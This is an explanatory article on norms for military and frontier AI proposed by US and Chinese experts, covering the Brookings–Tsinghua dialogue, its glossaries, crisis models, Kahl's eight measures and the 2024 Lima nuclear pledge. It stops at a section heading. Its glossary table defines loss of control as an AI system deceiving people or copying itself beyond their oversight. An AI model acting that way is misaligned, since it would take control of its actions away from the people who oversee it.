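# Proposals by US and Chinese experts for international norms on artificial intelligence

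## What a norm is and how the two countries talk about AI

Since 2019, experts from the United States and China have proposed international norms for artificial intelligence (AI) that both governments might accept. An international norm is a standard of conduct that states expect one another to follow, whether or not a treaty makes it binding. Their proposals concern weapons, nuclear command, accidents, terrorism, the testing of new models and the most advanced systems that companies are trying to build. Many began in private meetings of scholars, scientists and former officials, and the two countries' presidents have since endorsed at least one.

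### Norms, treaties and other instruments

Scholars of international relations mostly agree that a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", as Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define it in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. A norm concerns what a state ought to do, so a state that departs from one can expect disapproval and will usually offer a justification. That justification is evidence that the norm exists. In their example, the United States went on using landmines in South Korea in the 1990s and explained why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the United States would have had nothing to explain if there had been no emerging norm against mines.

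A norm can therefore exist while states break it. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate a norm's existence from any change in behavior, so that it is possible to ask whether the norm made a difference. Norms also vary in strength. Some hold only in one region, and agreement often becomes widespread only after a critical mass of states has accepted the standard. A rule that only the United States and China share is a small-scale norm, and it may or may not spread.

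A treaty is more formal than a norm. Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. States that join a treaty must keep it. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, for example, forbids its members to use anti-personnel mines. Neither the United States nor China has joined, so the treaty does not bind them, although the American explanations about Korea suggest that the norm still influenced US policy. Many agreements between presidents are not treaties. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement could become a norm, but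 it is not a treaty unless the two governments write it down and accept it as law.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or information exchange, that makes a rival's conduct easier to predict without limiting its weapons or technology. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily tell one another about major military activities. The best-known example is the direct line between their leaders that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963 for use in a military crisis. The two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

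Governments disagree about the purpose of confidence-building measures. Puscas recounts that at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted that these measures must not replace a binding instrument. Russia considered them worthwhile in themselves, and the United Kingdom argued that any binding instrument would still need them to work in practice. The same disagreement arises over proposals for AI, because a modest first step can prepare the way for a binding rule or give governments a reason to delay one.

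Technical standards are the work of engineers more than diplomats. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as quoted by HL7 UK, defines a standard as a document that experts establish by consensus and a recognised body approves, and that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. ISO 668, for example, gives the dimensions of one series of shipping containers, and BIC's *Key ISO Standards* ranks it as the most important standard for that series. Companies follow it because a container of the wrong size is useless to them, and no one thinks worse of a government if they don't. Standards can still matter to norms. If two countries promised to test their AI models before release, the promise would mean little until someone had written down what counts as a test.

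Two other terms recur in the proposals. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that the parties agree never to allow. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, said that governments had spent years discussing responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Without the technology to verify it, Lu said, they ended up accusing each other of breaking the norms.

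### Official talks and Track II talks

An official dialogue, also called Track I, consists of talks between serving officials of the two governments. The first one on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the officials kept mostly to their governments' grievances. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a new official dialogue, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI of every kind. The White House said that China had agreed to the term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

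A Track II dialogue is a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments but may be close to them. In a mixed form, called Track 1.5, serving officials join them. Days after the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese specialists "with close government ties" held a Track II session in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

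The longest-running Track II dialogue on military AI is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, started it, and the two teams first met in October 2019. By January 2025 they had held 11 rounds, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, had by then led the American team for a couple of years.

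The China-U.S. Green Fund and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations jointly run another dialogue, on the digital economy. Its eighth meeting, in Beijing in October 2025, brought together former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry for off-the-record talks. Their joint recommendations appear in the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of discussions between scientists. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) describes them as a complement to official initiatives. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) urges the organisers of unofficial talks to include more scientists and technical experts.

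Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua teams explained how they worked in the 2025 Brookings webinar. For the first few years they published nothing. They left time for dinners and side conversations, which Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, considered among its most useful features. Before the early rounds each team wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thought the memos on how AI systems fail had the greatest effect. Planners in either country have an excuse to cut corners on safety if they believe that their counterparts do not understand these failures and so are not guarding against them. A memo removes that excuse if it shows that the other side does understand them.

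The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios and wrote them so that either country could have been responsible for the accident. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most. The teams also produced a joint glossary. Karman Lucero argued in Project Syndicate in August 2024 that the two countries hold starkly different views of what "AI governance" means and what an "AI dialogue" should accomplish.

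Track II appeals to governments mainly because it gives them deniability. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, made this argument in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with Ryan Hass, another former official. Experts can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability" about the results. A government can adopt some or all of a promising idea, and no one in office will have proposed the ideas that prove embarrassing. Another reason, Edelman said, is that people in government do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies.

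In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, an account from the Tsinghua side, Xiao and Zhu (2024) report that both institutions invited official observers to the meetings and sent summary reports to government departments. They also argue that such meetings keep a channel open when official diplomacy is going badly. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* similarly explains that the teams were discreet because they hoped this would help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

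Deniability has drawbacks, though, and Hass noted that he had met scepticism about Track II both inside government and since leaving it. Participants cannot promise anything, since, as Edelman conceded, "We are not the government," and governments can ignore their ideas. Outsiders also have difficulty telling how much influence the talks have had. Kahl told the webinar audience that the two teams had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. The sequence suggests that the talks may have contributed, and the summary reports offer a plausible account of how. But officials could have arrived at the principle without help, and a government that values deniability has little reason to say where it got an idea.

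Politics affects the dialogue even though it is unofficial. Xiao Qian, who has taken part on the Chinese side from the start, said in the webinar that the talks became harder as more sanctions came out and that tension between the countries had limited what the teams achieved. Export controls, mainly US limits on selling advanced chips to China, are a leading source of that tension. Edelman says the dialogue has survived without mutual trust because of a "mutual interest" in avoiding an unintended conflict.

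### Why these two countries, and what is missing

The United States and China lead the world in AI. Rogelberg (2026), writing in Fortune about Stanford University's AI Index, reported that China had nearly closed the gap with the United States in AI model performance and led in patents, publications and industrial robot installations. If either country rejected a rule, that rule would not cover a large share of the most capable systems.

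The case for starting with two countries also rests on history. Meserole said that the founders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had looked at how norms against the spread of nuclear weapons developed, and concluded that they formed between the two superpowers first and then spread to others. The founders hoped AI would follow the same course. The comparison has limits, some of which Edelman pointed out in the Brookings podcast. Private companies invented modern AI with help from universities, so no state has a monopoly on it. Many poorer countries also feel that they receive the rules of AI without helping to write them, and they may not welcome a norm agreed between only two powers.

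No binding global treaty governs AI. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023, but that was a political statement without legal force. The proposals by American and Chinese experts address six gaps:

- On the battlefield, the two militaries have no detailed common rule on human control, which is the requirement that a person, not an AI system, makes a given decision and is able to refuse it.
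- On nuclear weapons, the principle that the presidents endorsed in 2024 leaves open what AI may do in the steps that lead up to a launch decision, such as the detection of an attack.
- For AI incidents, meaning failures, misuse or unexpected actions of an AI system that cause or threaten serious harm, the two governments agreed in 2026 to create a channel, but Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using it.
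- Both countries fear that non-state actors, meaning groups or people acting for no government, such as terrorists or criminals, will use AI for biological or cyber attacks, and they have no settled way to work together against it.
- Developers in each country test their own frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) without an agreed way to compare methods, a problem that MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would approach through a modest exchange of technical best practices.
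- The two governments do not accept a common forum for writing global rules, and in the same week of November 2026 that they met in Shenzhen, the headline was Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Timeline

- October 2019: The Brookings and Tsinghua teams hold their first meeting on AI and national security.
- November 2023: The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration.
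- 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi endorse an official dialogue on AI.
- 14 May 2024: Officials of the two governments hold their first AI talks, in Geneva.
- August 2024: The Brookings and Tsinghua teams publish their glossary of AI terms.
- November 2024: In Lima, Biden and Xi endorse human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- First half of 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing, announce that official AI talks will resume.
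- September 2026: At a summit in Washington, the two governments agree on a new dialogue and an incident channel.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree on human involvement in military decisions.

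## Proposals for military AI from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams first published proposals in December 2020, after three one-day meetings. Their leaders, Fu Ying and John Allen, each wrote an essay for *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), which appeared in Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, a sponsor of the talks. Allen wrote that the two governments had no sustained dialogue on AI and national security at the time, and that each was warily watching the other develop AI weapons. The teams have since published parallel glossaries and, in November 2025, a paper with more specific measures.

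### Regulating AI weapons instead of banning them

Allen reported that the teams had discussed whether some targets or places should be off limits to AI weapons, and how commanders can keep force proportionate and under human supervision so that a clash does not escalate by accident. They also discussed whether some data should be off limits for training weapons, and whether countries should promise not to corrupt one another's training data, for example to make a weapon mistake civilian targets for military ones. The last question was what part the United States and China should play in building international norms.

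Both teams affirmed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the dialogue should continue. They singled out the legal principles of distinction, which requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilian ones, and proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Allen added that both the developers and the operators of AI weapons would need training in these rules and would have to answer for breaches. Neither essay contains an agreed list of forbidden targets or data, and both militaries already had to obey the two legal principles.

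Fu argued that governments should require AI weapons to conform to existing law instead of banning them. She did not dispute the moral claim, made by supporters of a ban, that no machine should have power over human life. But she thought that a worldwide consensus on a ban would be hard to reach, that the negotiations would drag on, and that AI was developing so fast that its military use was "all but inevitable". She told a forum at Tsinghua the next day that she hoped for an "inclusive international governance committee" to draw up norms, as Zheng reported in *China-US relations*.

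How much this would restrict military AI depends on how strictly governments interpret the law. Fu doubted that existing AI could reliably distinguish military from civilian targets and avoid excessive damage. If governments treated any weapon that fails those tests as unlawful, regulation would amount to a ban on some systems. Little would change under a looser interpretation, because each military would certify its own weapons. Supporters of a ban could also reply that military use of AI becomes inevitable partly because the leading powers treat it as inevitable.

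Fu described two other technical risks. Biased or contaminated data can mislead the people who rely on it. If another country corrupted a reconnaissance system's training data, for example, commanders might deploy forces based on false information. Machines also lack human intuition and a sense of responsibility, which makes it hard to divide work between them and soldiers. She wanted countries to prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk", but did not explain how to test for this.

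The Chinese team's most concrete idea was to grade weapons by autonomy. Fu named five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The grades were meant to clarify what people must do at each level. A rule might, for example, require a person to approve every strike by a highly automated weapon. But the essay only names the levels and sets no thresholds between them. A weapon can also have several kinds of autonomy. A drone may fly itself to an area but need a person's order to fire, and a single grade for the whole drone would hide this important difference.

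Allen argued for acting soon, while most AI weapons were still immature and few militaries had deployed them widely. Once armed forces had paid for such systems and planned around them, he expected them to be much less willing to give them up. That opportunity has largely passed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that by May 2025 AI was already part of "a growing number of deployed weapon systems", including uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines. CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, was less worried than Allen about a runaway arms race. A month after the essays, it judged that military spending on AI was still fairly modest and looked more like the routine adoption of a new technology, though it agreed that the risks were real and needed practical steps.

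### Two glossaries

In *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, Gardels, the essays' editor, presented the dialogue as a path toward a code of conduct. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams turned to definitions instead. A different group of Chinese, American and international experts drafted the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* over two years.

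The teams worked on shared definitions because they kept misunderstanding each other. Colin Kahl told the Brookings webinar in 2025 that the lack of such definitions had limited how precisely each team could understand the other's views. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua's center who joined the terminology group in 2023, said everyone agreed that governments should manage the risks of AI, but it was unclear which risks were new and which were old cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse. Definitions also gave the teams something to work on when other discussions between the two countries were becoming harder.

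People in another Track II dialogue had the same experience. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons. They understood their differences only after both sides wrote down their definitions. They could misunderstand even simple words, since what the Americans called a "system" might be translated into Chinese as a "platform".

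Xiao Qian said in the webinar that the Chinese team had taken encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. If five nuclear powers could agree on such sensitive terms, two countries might be able to do the same for AI. However, the teams chose an easier route and did not try to merge their definitions. According to Brookings, when they discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, they compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published.

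The two teams released the resulting "common" glossary in August 2024 as a pair of documents, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The American experts stress that none of their definitions is official. The Chinese working group was closer to the armed forces. Its members included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, and it quoted government papers at length.

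Both teams have added terms about risk. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they put forward 20 terms in Munich in February 2025 and that each side defined nine of them. Three terms in the glossaries show how much the definitions can differ.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | After activation, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is able to override it | Unacceptable if it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond what people predict; acceptable if it stays under human control and people can intervene at any time |
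| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have proper training on a well-tested weapon | People confirm the critical steps of a mission, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike |
| Loss of control | People are unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | An AI system does not operate according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene |

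The Chinese definition of an unacceptable weapon comes from a working paper that Beijing submitted to UN talks in 2022. In it, China argues that states should prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five traits, so one with a working off switch would not be prohibited, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop. The American definition, from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, is far wider and includes many weapons that an operator supervises. But the directive allows such weapons if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the two governments announced a ban on "autonomous weapons", they could be promising very different things.

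The American and Chinese experts also differ on what meaningful human control requires, and neither standard is simply stricter than the other. If an officer approves each strike with a tap on a screen but has no time to look at the target, the officer has confirmed the critical steps, as the Chinese experts ask, without making the informed decision that the Americans require. If a well-trained crew studies an area carefully and then releases a weapon that chooses its own targets there, the crew could plausibly meet the American standard, but no one has confirmed the individual targets. The Chinese experts also note that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' phrase, not an official military term.

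Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) criticises the dialogue because, more than a year after the first glossaries came out, the two teams still had not agreed on a shared one, and words such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" could be read in different ways. The description is fair, although the teams had set out to compare definitions, not merge them. Dong defended the approach by saying the discussions of human control were meant to reveal how each country's technological traditions and security culture shaped its views. That helps negotiators anticipate where the two sides will disagree over a draft, but a pledge will still need a single text that both governments read in the same way.

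The Chinese team took longer to define "loss of control". Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). His definition is broader than the American one because it covers a drone that strays from its mission even if an operator can still bring it home. Li also borrowed two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions, and "effective control" only if it ordered the particular act. By analogy, a commander who planned a drone swarm's mission would have overall control of the swarm, but would have effective control of a given strike only after ordering it.

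The work on terms has reached the United Nations. In June 2026, Xiao set out China's understanding of key military AI concepts at informal UN consultations in Geneva, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva*.

### How a military crisis could start

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (November 2025), Melanie Sisson, a member of the American team, proposed a method for deciding what the two countries should do with the definitions. She sets out a model, Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian reply in separate parts, and she closes the discussion. Tsinghua posted the reply by Xiao (2025) on 18 November, two days after the teams finished their 13th meeting, in Dubai. That meeting concentrated on sorting AI risks into tiers, according to Tsinghua CISS's news report (2025).

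Sisson divides what she calls an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

1. Initiation: an AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way.
2. Action: a military platform does something that other states can observe.
3. Effect: the action harms people, infrastructure, military forces or the natural environment.
4. Response: the injured state tries to limit the damage, fights back or retaliates.

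If the injured state responds with its own AI systems, those systems can also fail or provoke the other state, and the crisis may escalate. Sisson uses "governance" for measures that make a crisis less likely and "preparedness" for measures that reduce the harm if one occurs.

She distinguishes three kinds of technical failure: errors in the AI model that engineers may be able to identify, errors they may be unable to identify because the model is a "black box" or malicious, and signals distorted by nature, such as by a disturbance in space. She divides government uses into four kinds, according to whether they disrupt or destroy something and whether they are intentional or result from an accident or unauthorised act. For example, flooding a rival's sensors with false data would be an intentional disruption, while a swarm shooting down an aircraft without authority would be an unauthorised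 destruction.

Such a crisis is dangerous because the injured state sees the action before it knows the cause. Participants in the other Track II dialogue considered a scenario in which a weapon from one fictional country hits another's plane and kills the pilot because of an algorithm's error, without anyone intending the attack. A former US official told DefenseScoop that the participants quickly realised that neither country would believe the other's claim of an accident. The claim would be credible only if the government making it had already done immense work on safety standards and transparency. In Sisson's terms, the crisis began with a technical failure, but the injured country would respond as if to intentional destruction.

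Sun, a fellow at Tsinghua's center, thought the model needed more detail about both machines and politics. In Sun's view, crises usually arise when several actors misread one another or act maliciously, and seldom from one machine or one country acting alone. Xiao replied that the two countries must first find a way out of their security dilemma. Sisson accepted that the model leaves much out. She had wanted something between highly technical discussions, which decision-makers cannot follow, and those so abstract that no general principle emerges.

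### Which risks to govern first

The US and Chinese governments cannot regulate everything at once, and Sisson describes three ways they could choose where to begin. They can rank harmful events by risk, which is probability multiplied by seriousness. They can count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system would cause a crisis. Or they can rank technologies by maturity and start with those closest to use.

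An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. None of these numbers describes a real system.

| System | Seriousness (1 to 10) | Yearly probability of failure | Risk | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until ready for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance software | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| Cyber tool | 6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 12 | 1 |
| Drone swarm | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 7 | 3 |

The surveillance software ranks first by risk and the drone swarm last. The swarm would overtake the software if its yearly probability of failure were above 0.0375 instead of 0.02. At 0.05, its risk would be 8 × 0.05 = 0.40, the highest in the ranking. The cyber tool ranks first by number of scenarios, the surveillance software by maturity, because it is already in use, and the swarm by seriousness alone.

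Sisson says that there is no widely accepted way to estimate these probabilities, and the example suggests why one would be hard to develop. Suppose analysts watched 20 swarms for a year, and the swarms' failures were independent of one another. If the true yearly probability of failure were 0.02, the analysts would see no failures about 67% of the time. If it were 0.05, they would still see none about 36% of the time. A year without failures would therefore give them little basis for choosing between the two figures, even though those figures put the swarm at opposite ends of the list. Governments also prefer to keep real military failures secret.

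Seriousness is easier to discuss, although scoring it also requires judgement. In the Brookings glossary, the American experts call a risk catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. This definition helps in scoring the most serious events, but a collision between two drones falls far below its threshold.

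A count of scenarios will always be incomplete because no one can foresee them all, and a very long list may only mean that analysts have studied one system more closely than another. Sun considers maturity the most practical guide because it directs attention to systems that militaries are about to deploy. But an "immature" technology can suddenly come into use, so Sun recommends writing rules for mature systems first while continuing to monitor the others. In the invented example, the two countries would write rules for the surveillance software now, monitor the swarm, and revise its priority as they learned more.

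Sisson sees no reason to trust one method more than another, but warns governments not to use this as an excuse to do nothing. Politics could make the choice harder than she suggests, because a country that leads in drone swarms has reason to prefer a ranking that leaves them until last, while its rival has reason to want them addressed first.

### Kahl's eight measures

Kahl's reply to Sisson contains the paper's eight most specific proposals, which are his own and not the agreed position of both teams. He doubts that verifiable agreements on deployment can be reached soon, partly because military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, so he calls his proposals "no-regrets" measures. Most of them are confidence-building measures.

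1. The two countries would compile a common classification of AI failures and incidents, sorted by risk, number of scenarios and nearness in time. At present each military has its own idea of what can go wrong. A shared list would let one government tell the other what kind of failure had occurred, in words that both had already agreed.

2. They would define dangerous military actions by AI systems, using Sisson's four kinds of government use. This addresses disagreement about intent and severity. An operator who jams a drone may think of it as a minor disruption, while the drone's owner treats the loss of the aircraft as its destruction.

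3. They would exchange their principles for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapons, and describe how they document the tests, but would keep the code secret. Neither country now knows how careful the other is. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop recalled a Chinese participant in the other dialogue proposing a "75% safety level", perhaps as a joke, which shocked the Americans. That group of experts or a similar one later managed to write down common methods, in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), after nearly two years of discussion. So the exchange is feasible between experts, though militaries may be less willing.

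4. They would notify each other of peacetime exercises involving AI systems such as drone swarms, and afterwards share lessons about safety. This is the Helsinki method applied to new weapons. It is meant to stop one side from mistaking an exercise for the start of an attack.

5. They would agree on a standard procedure for communicating when an AI platform has unintended effects. Without one, officials would have to improvise an explanation during a crisis, to people inclined to disbelieve them.

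6. They would protect official and military channels against faked text and voices, promise not to use AI to imitate or manipulate each other's messages, and agree on ways to verify who is speaking. A crisis line is of little use if the person who answers it cannot be sure that the caller is real.

7. They would pledge that in peacetime encounters, for example when fighters intercept an aircraft or ships shadow one another, no weapon will fire unless a person has authorised it. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only nuclear weapons, and this would extend human control to the conventional encounters that the two militaries have routinely.

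8. They would add to the 2024 statement a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications. The existing statement does not stop either country from using AI to attack the systems through which the other would decide on a launch and carry it out.

The measures would require little of governments, which could adopt any of them without the rest. They would also leave large parts of military AI uncovered. The pledge on human authorisation applies only in peacetime, so it would lapse in a war, when AI weapons would be used most. None of the measures limits how many AI weapons a country may build or how capable they may become. Kahl argues that modest steps reduce the chance of misunderstanding and help prepare for a broader dialogue.

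The communication procedure has come closest to official adoption, since the two governments agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. Qi Haotian of Peking University had already proposed a short template for what officials might say over such a channel, in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). It covers when the anomaly occurred, which sector it affected, how confident officials are about who caused it, any signs of deception, and what they have done to contain it. Under Qi's proposal, officials would use the call only to establish whether the anomaly is real and whether it is spreading, not to settle who is to blame.

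### Showing that a person is in control

An outsider would struggle to check Kahl's pledge on peacetime encounters, because a pilot flying beside an armed drone cannot see whether a person far away must approve its shots. Sun addresses this problem in a reply to Sisson, arguing that the "credibility and authenticity" of human control must be demonstrable, not merely asserted. In many systems that nominally keep people in charge, their role has shrunk to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene.

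Engineers describe the human role in three ways. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person to approve its action. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without supervision. Sun wants different rules for different military tasks. Nuclear command and the identification of targets in lethal operations would need a person in or on the loop. Some surveillance and logistics tasks could gradually go unsupervised, provided that the systems are reliable and that investigators can later trace what they did.

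*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) supports going task by task, arguing that it is more useful to ask about particular military systems than about AI in general. It separates weapons from decision-support software, and within decision support it separates processing intelligence from recommending targets. Sun's approach also avoids the main weakness of Fu's five levels, because it attaches the human role to the task rather than to the weapon as a whole.

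The lighter rules for surveillance are open to question, however. The Chinese glossary makes a similar exception, because it holds that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if the drone plays no part in the steps leading to a strike. But a reconnaissance report may become the reason for a strike an hour later. Fu warned in 2020 that corrupted data could produce a false picture and that commanders could act on it. A person in the loop at the moment of firing can't easily correct a mistake that entered the system much earlier. Sun's condition that investigators be able to trace what happened would help only after the strike had hit people.

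Sun does not specify how a government would demonstrate human control to a rival. Judging by the American definition of meaningful human control, it might have to show how much operators know about a target, how they train, and how their weapons perform in tests. Records of how long operators take to decide, and how often they refuse a system's recommendation, would be better evidence. If an operator had approved 1,000 recommendations in a row, at four seconds each, an outside expert would doubt that the person was deciding anything, even though the approvals were genuine. But these records would also reveal a great deal about how the weapon works, so a military would have strong reasons to withhold them.

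Sun's other practical proposal is that militaries keep error logs. They would record mistakes that engineers can explain, such as those caused by flawed algorithms, imperfect data or disconnected sensors, and classify them by nature and impact. For mistakes that no one can yet explain, militaries would write regular reports on cases where a system's decision was far from the expected one. Sun's examples are a drone that misidentifies a target and a missile defence system that fails to recognise an incoming threat. Over time, the records would help engineers distinguish errors caused by a model's limits from those with unexpected outside causes.

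The logs could also supply some of the evidence that Sisson's risk formula lacks. Sun thinks no one can calculate the probability of failure today because there is too little data on real military failures. With a common format, the two countries' records would be comparable even if each kept its own secret, and the governments could later exchange totals without revealing individual cases. This exchange would require some trust, since neither side could easily tell whether the other had left out its worst failures.

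Sun goes further than Kahl in some respects and proposes that the United States, China and other leading powers agree on red lines for military AI. To slow an arms race, Sun suggests that countries announce deployments in advance, report on operations afterwards and hold joint crisis simulations. Kahl asks for advance notice only of exercises. Announcing a deployment would reveal much more than announcing an exercise, and a military that relies on surprise would resist it.

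The experts disagree about how soon the governments should act on these proposals. Stokes and Remler (2026), two analysts at CNAS, urged Trump in May to take up military AI with China and saw an opportunity to "define the rules of the road". Sun, in the volume that Xiao and colleagues published the following month, was more cautious and advised the governments to deepen the principles they already share before rushing into substantive military talks or technical cooperation. In the same volume, Qi wanted regular communication channels on military AI and discussion of codes of conduct. The dialogue's agenda had by then widened beyond weapons. At its 14th round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants discussed loss of control and the misuse of AI by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

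## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and the use of force

One idea from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, that people rather than AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, has clearly reached the leaders of both countries. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed it in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Two years later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on television that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed on a wider rule covering military decisions in general. Both governments put the nuclear pledge in writing, but the evidence for the wider rule is Bessent's statement.

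### The Lima statement

The two governments published separate accounts of the Lima meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English text of *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The close match suggests that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand.

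The accounts differ on the rest of the AI discussion. The Americans wrote that the leaders had also agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese ministry's English account includes neither point but mentions international cooperation and "AI for good for all". The sentence on nuclear weapons therefore contains the only restraint on military AI that both governments reported.

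Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) pointed out that it was new for China in particular. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* adds that China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months beforehand.

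### How much the experts contributed

Kahl has pointed out that the two teams agreed on this principle before the presidents did. In the 2025 Brookings webinar, Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, attributed the progress to the teams' common glossary. His claim is doubtful, because the glossary had come out only three months before Lima and a funder has a strong incentive to see results.

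The participants' recollections of their war games are better evidence. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, said that the first set already included AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the teams were ready for the subject, but found that fictional cases let them discuss what would otherwise have been too difficult. Lu Chuanying, who played on the Chinese side, remembered almost everyone insisting on a human in the loop because no one wanted events to get out of control. So experts in both countries had worked through the problem before their presidents took it up.

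However, American officials were promoting the same idea in public. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had committed the United States to human control of nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, called on China and Russia to make a similar commitment. The principle would have existed without the Track II dialogue, but the dialogue may have helped in a smaller way by giving Chinese officials a reason to think that their own specialists saw no trap in it.

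### What the nuclear sentence leaves open

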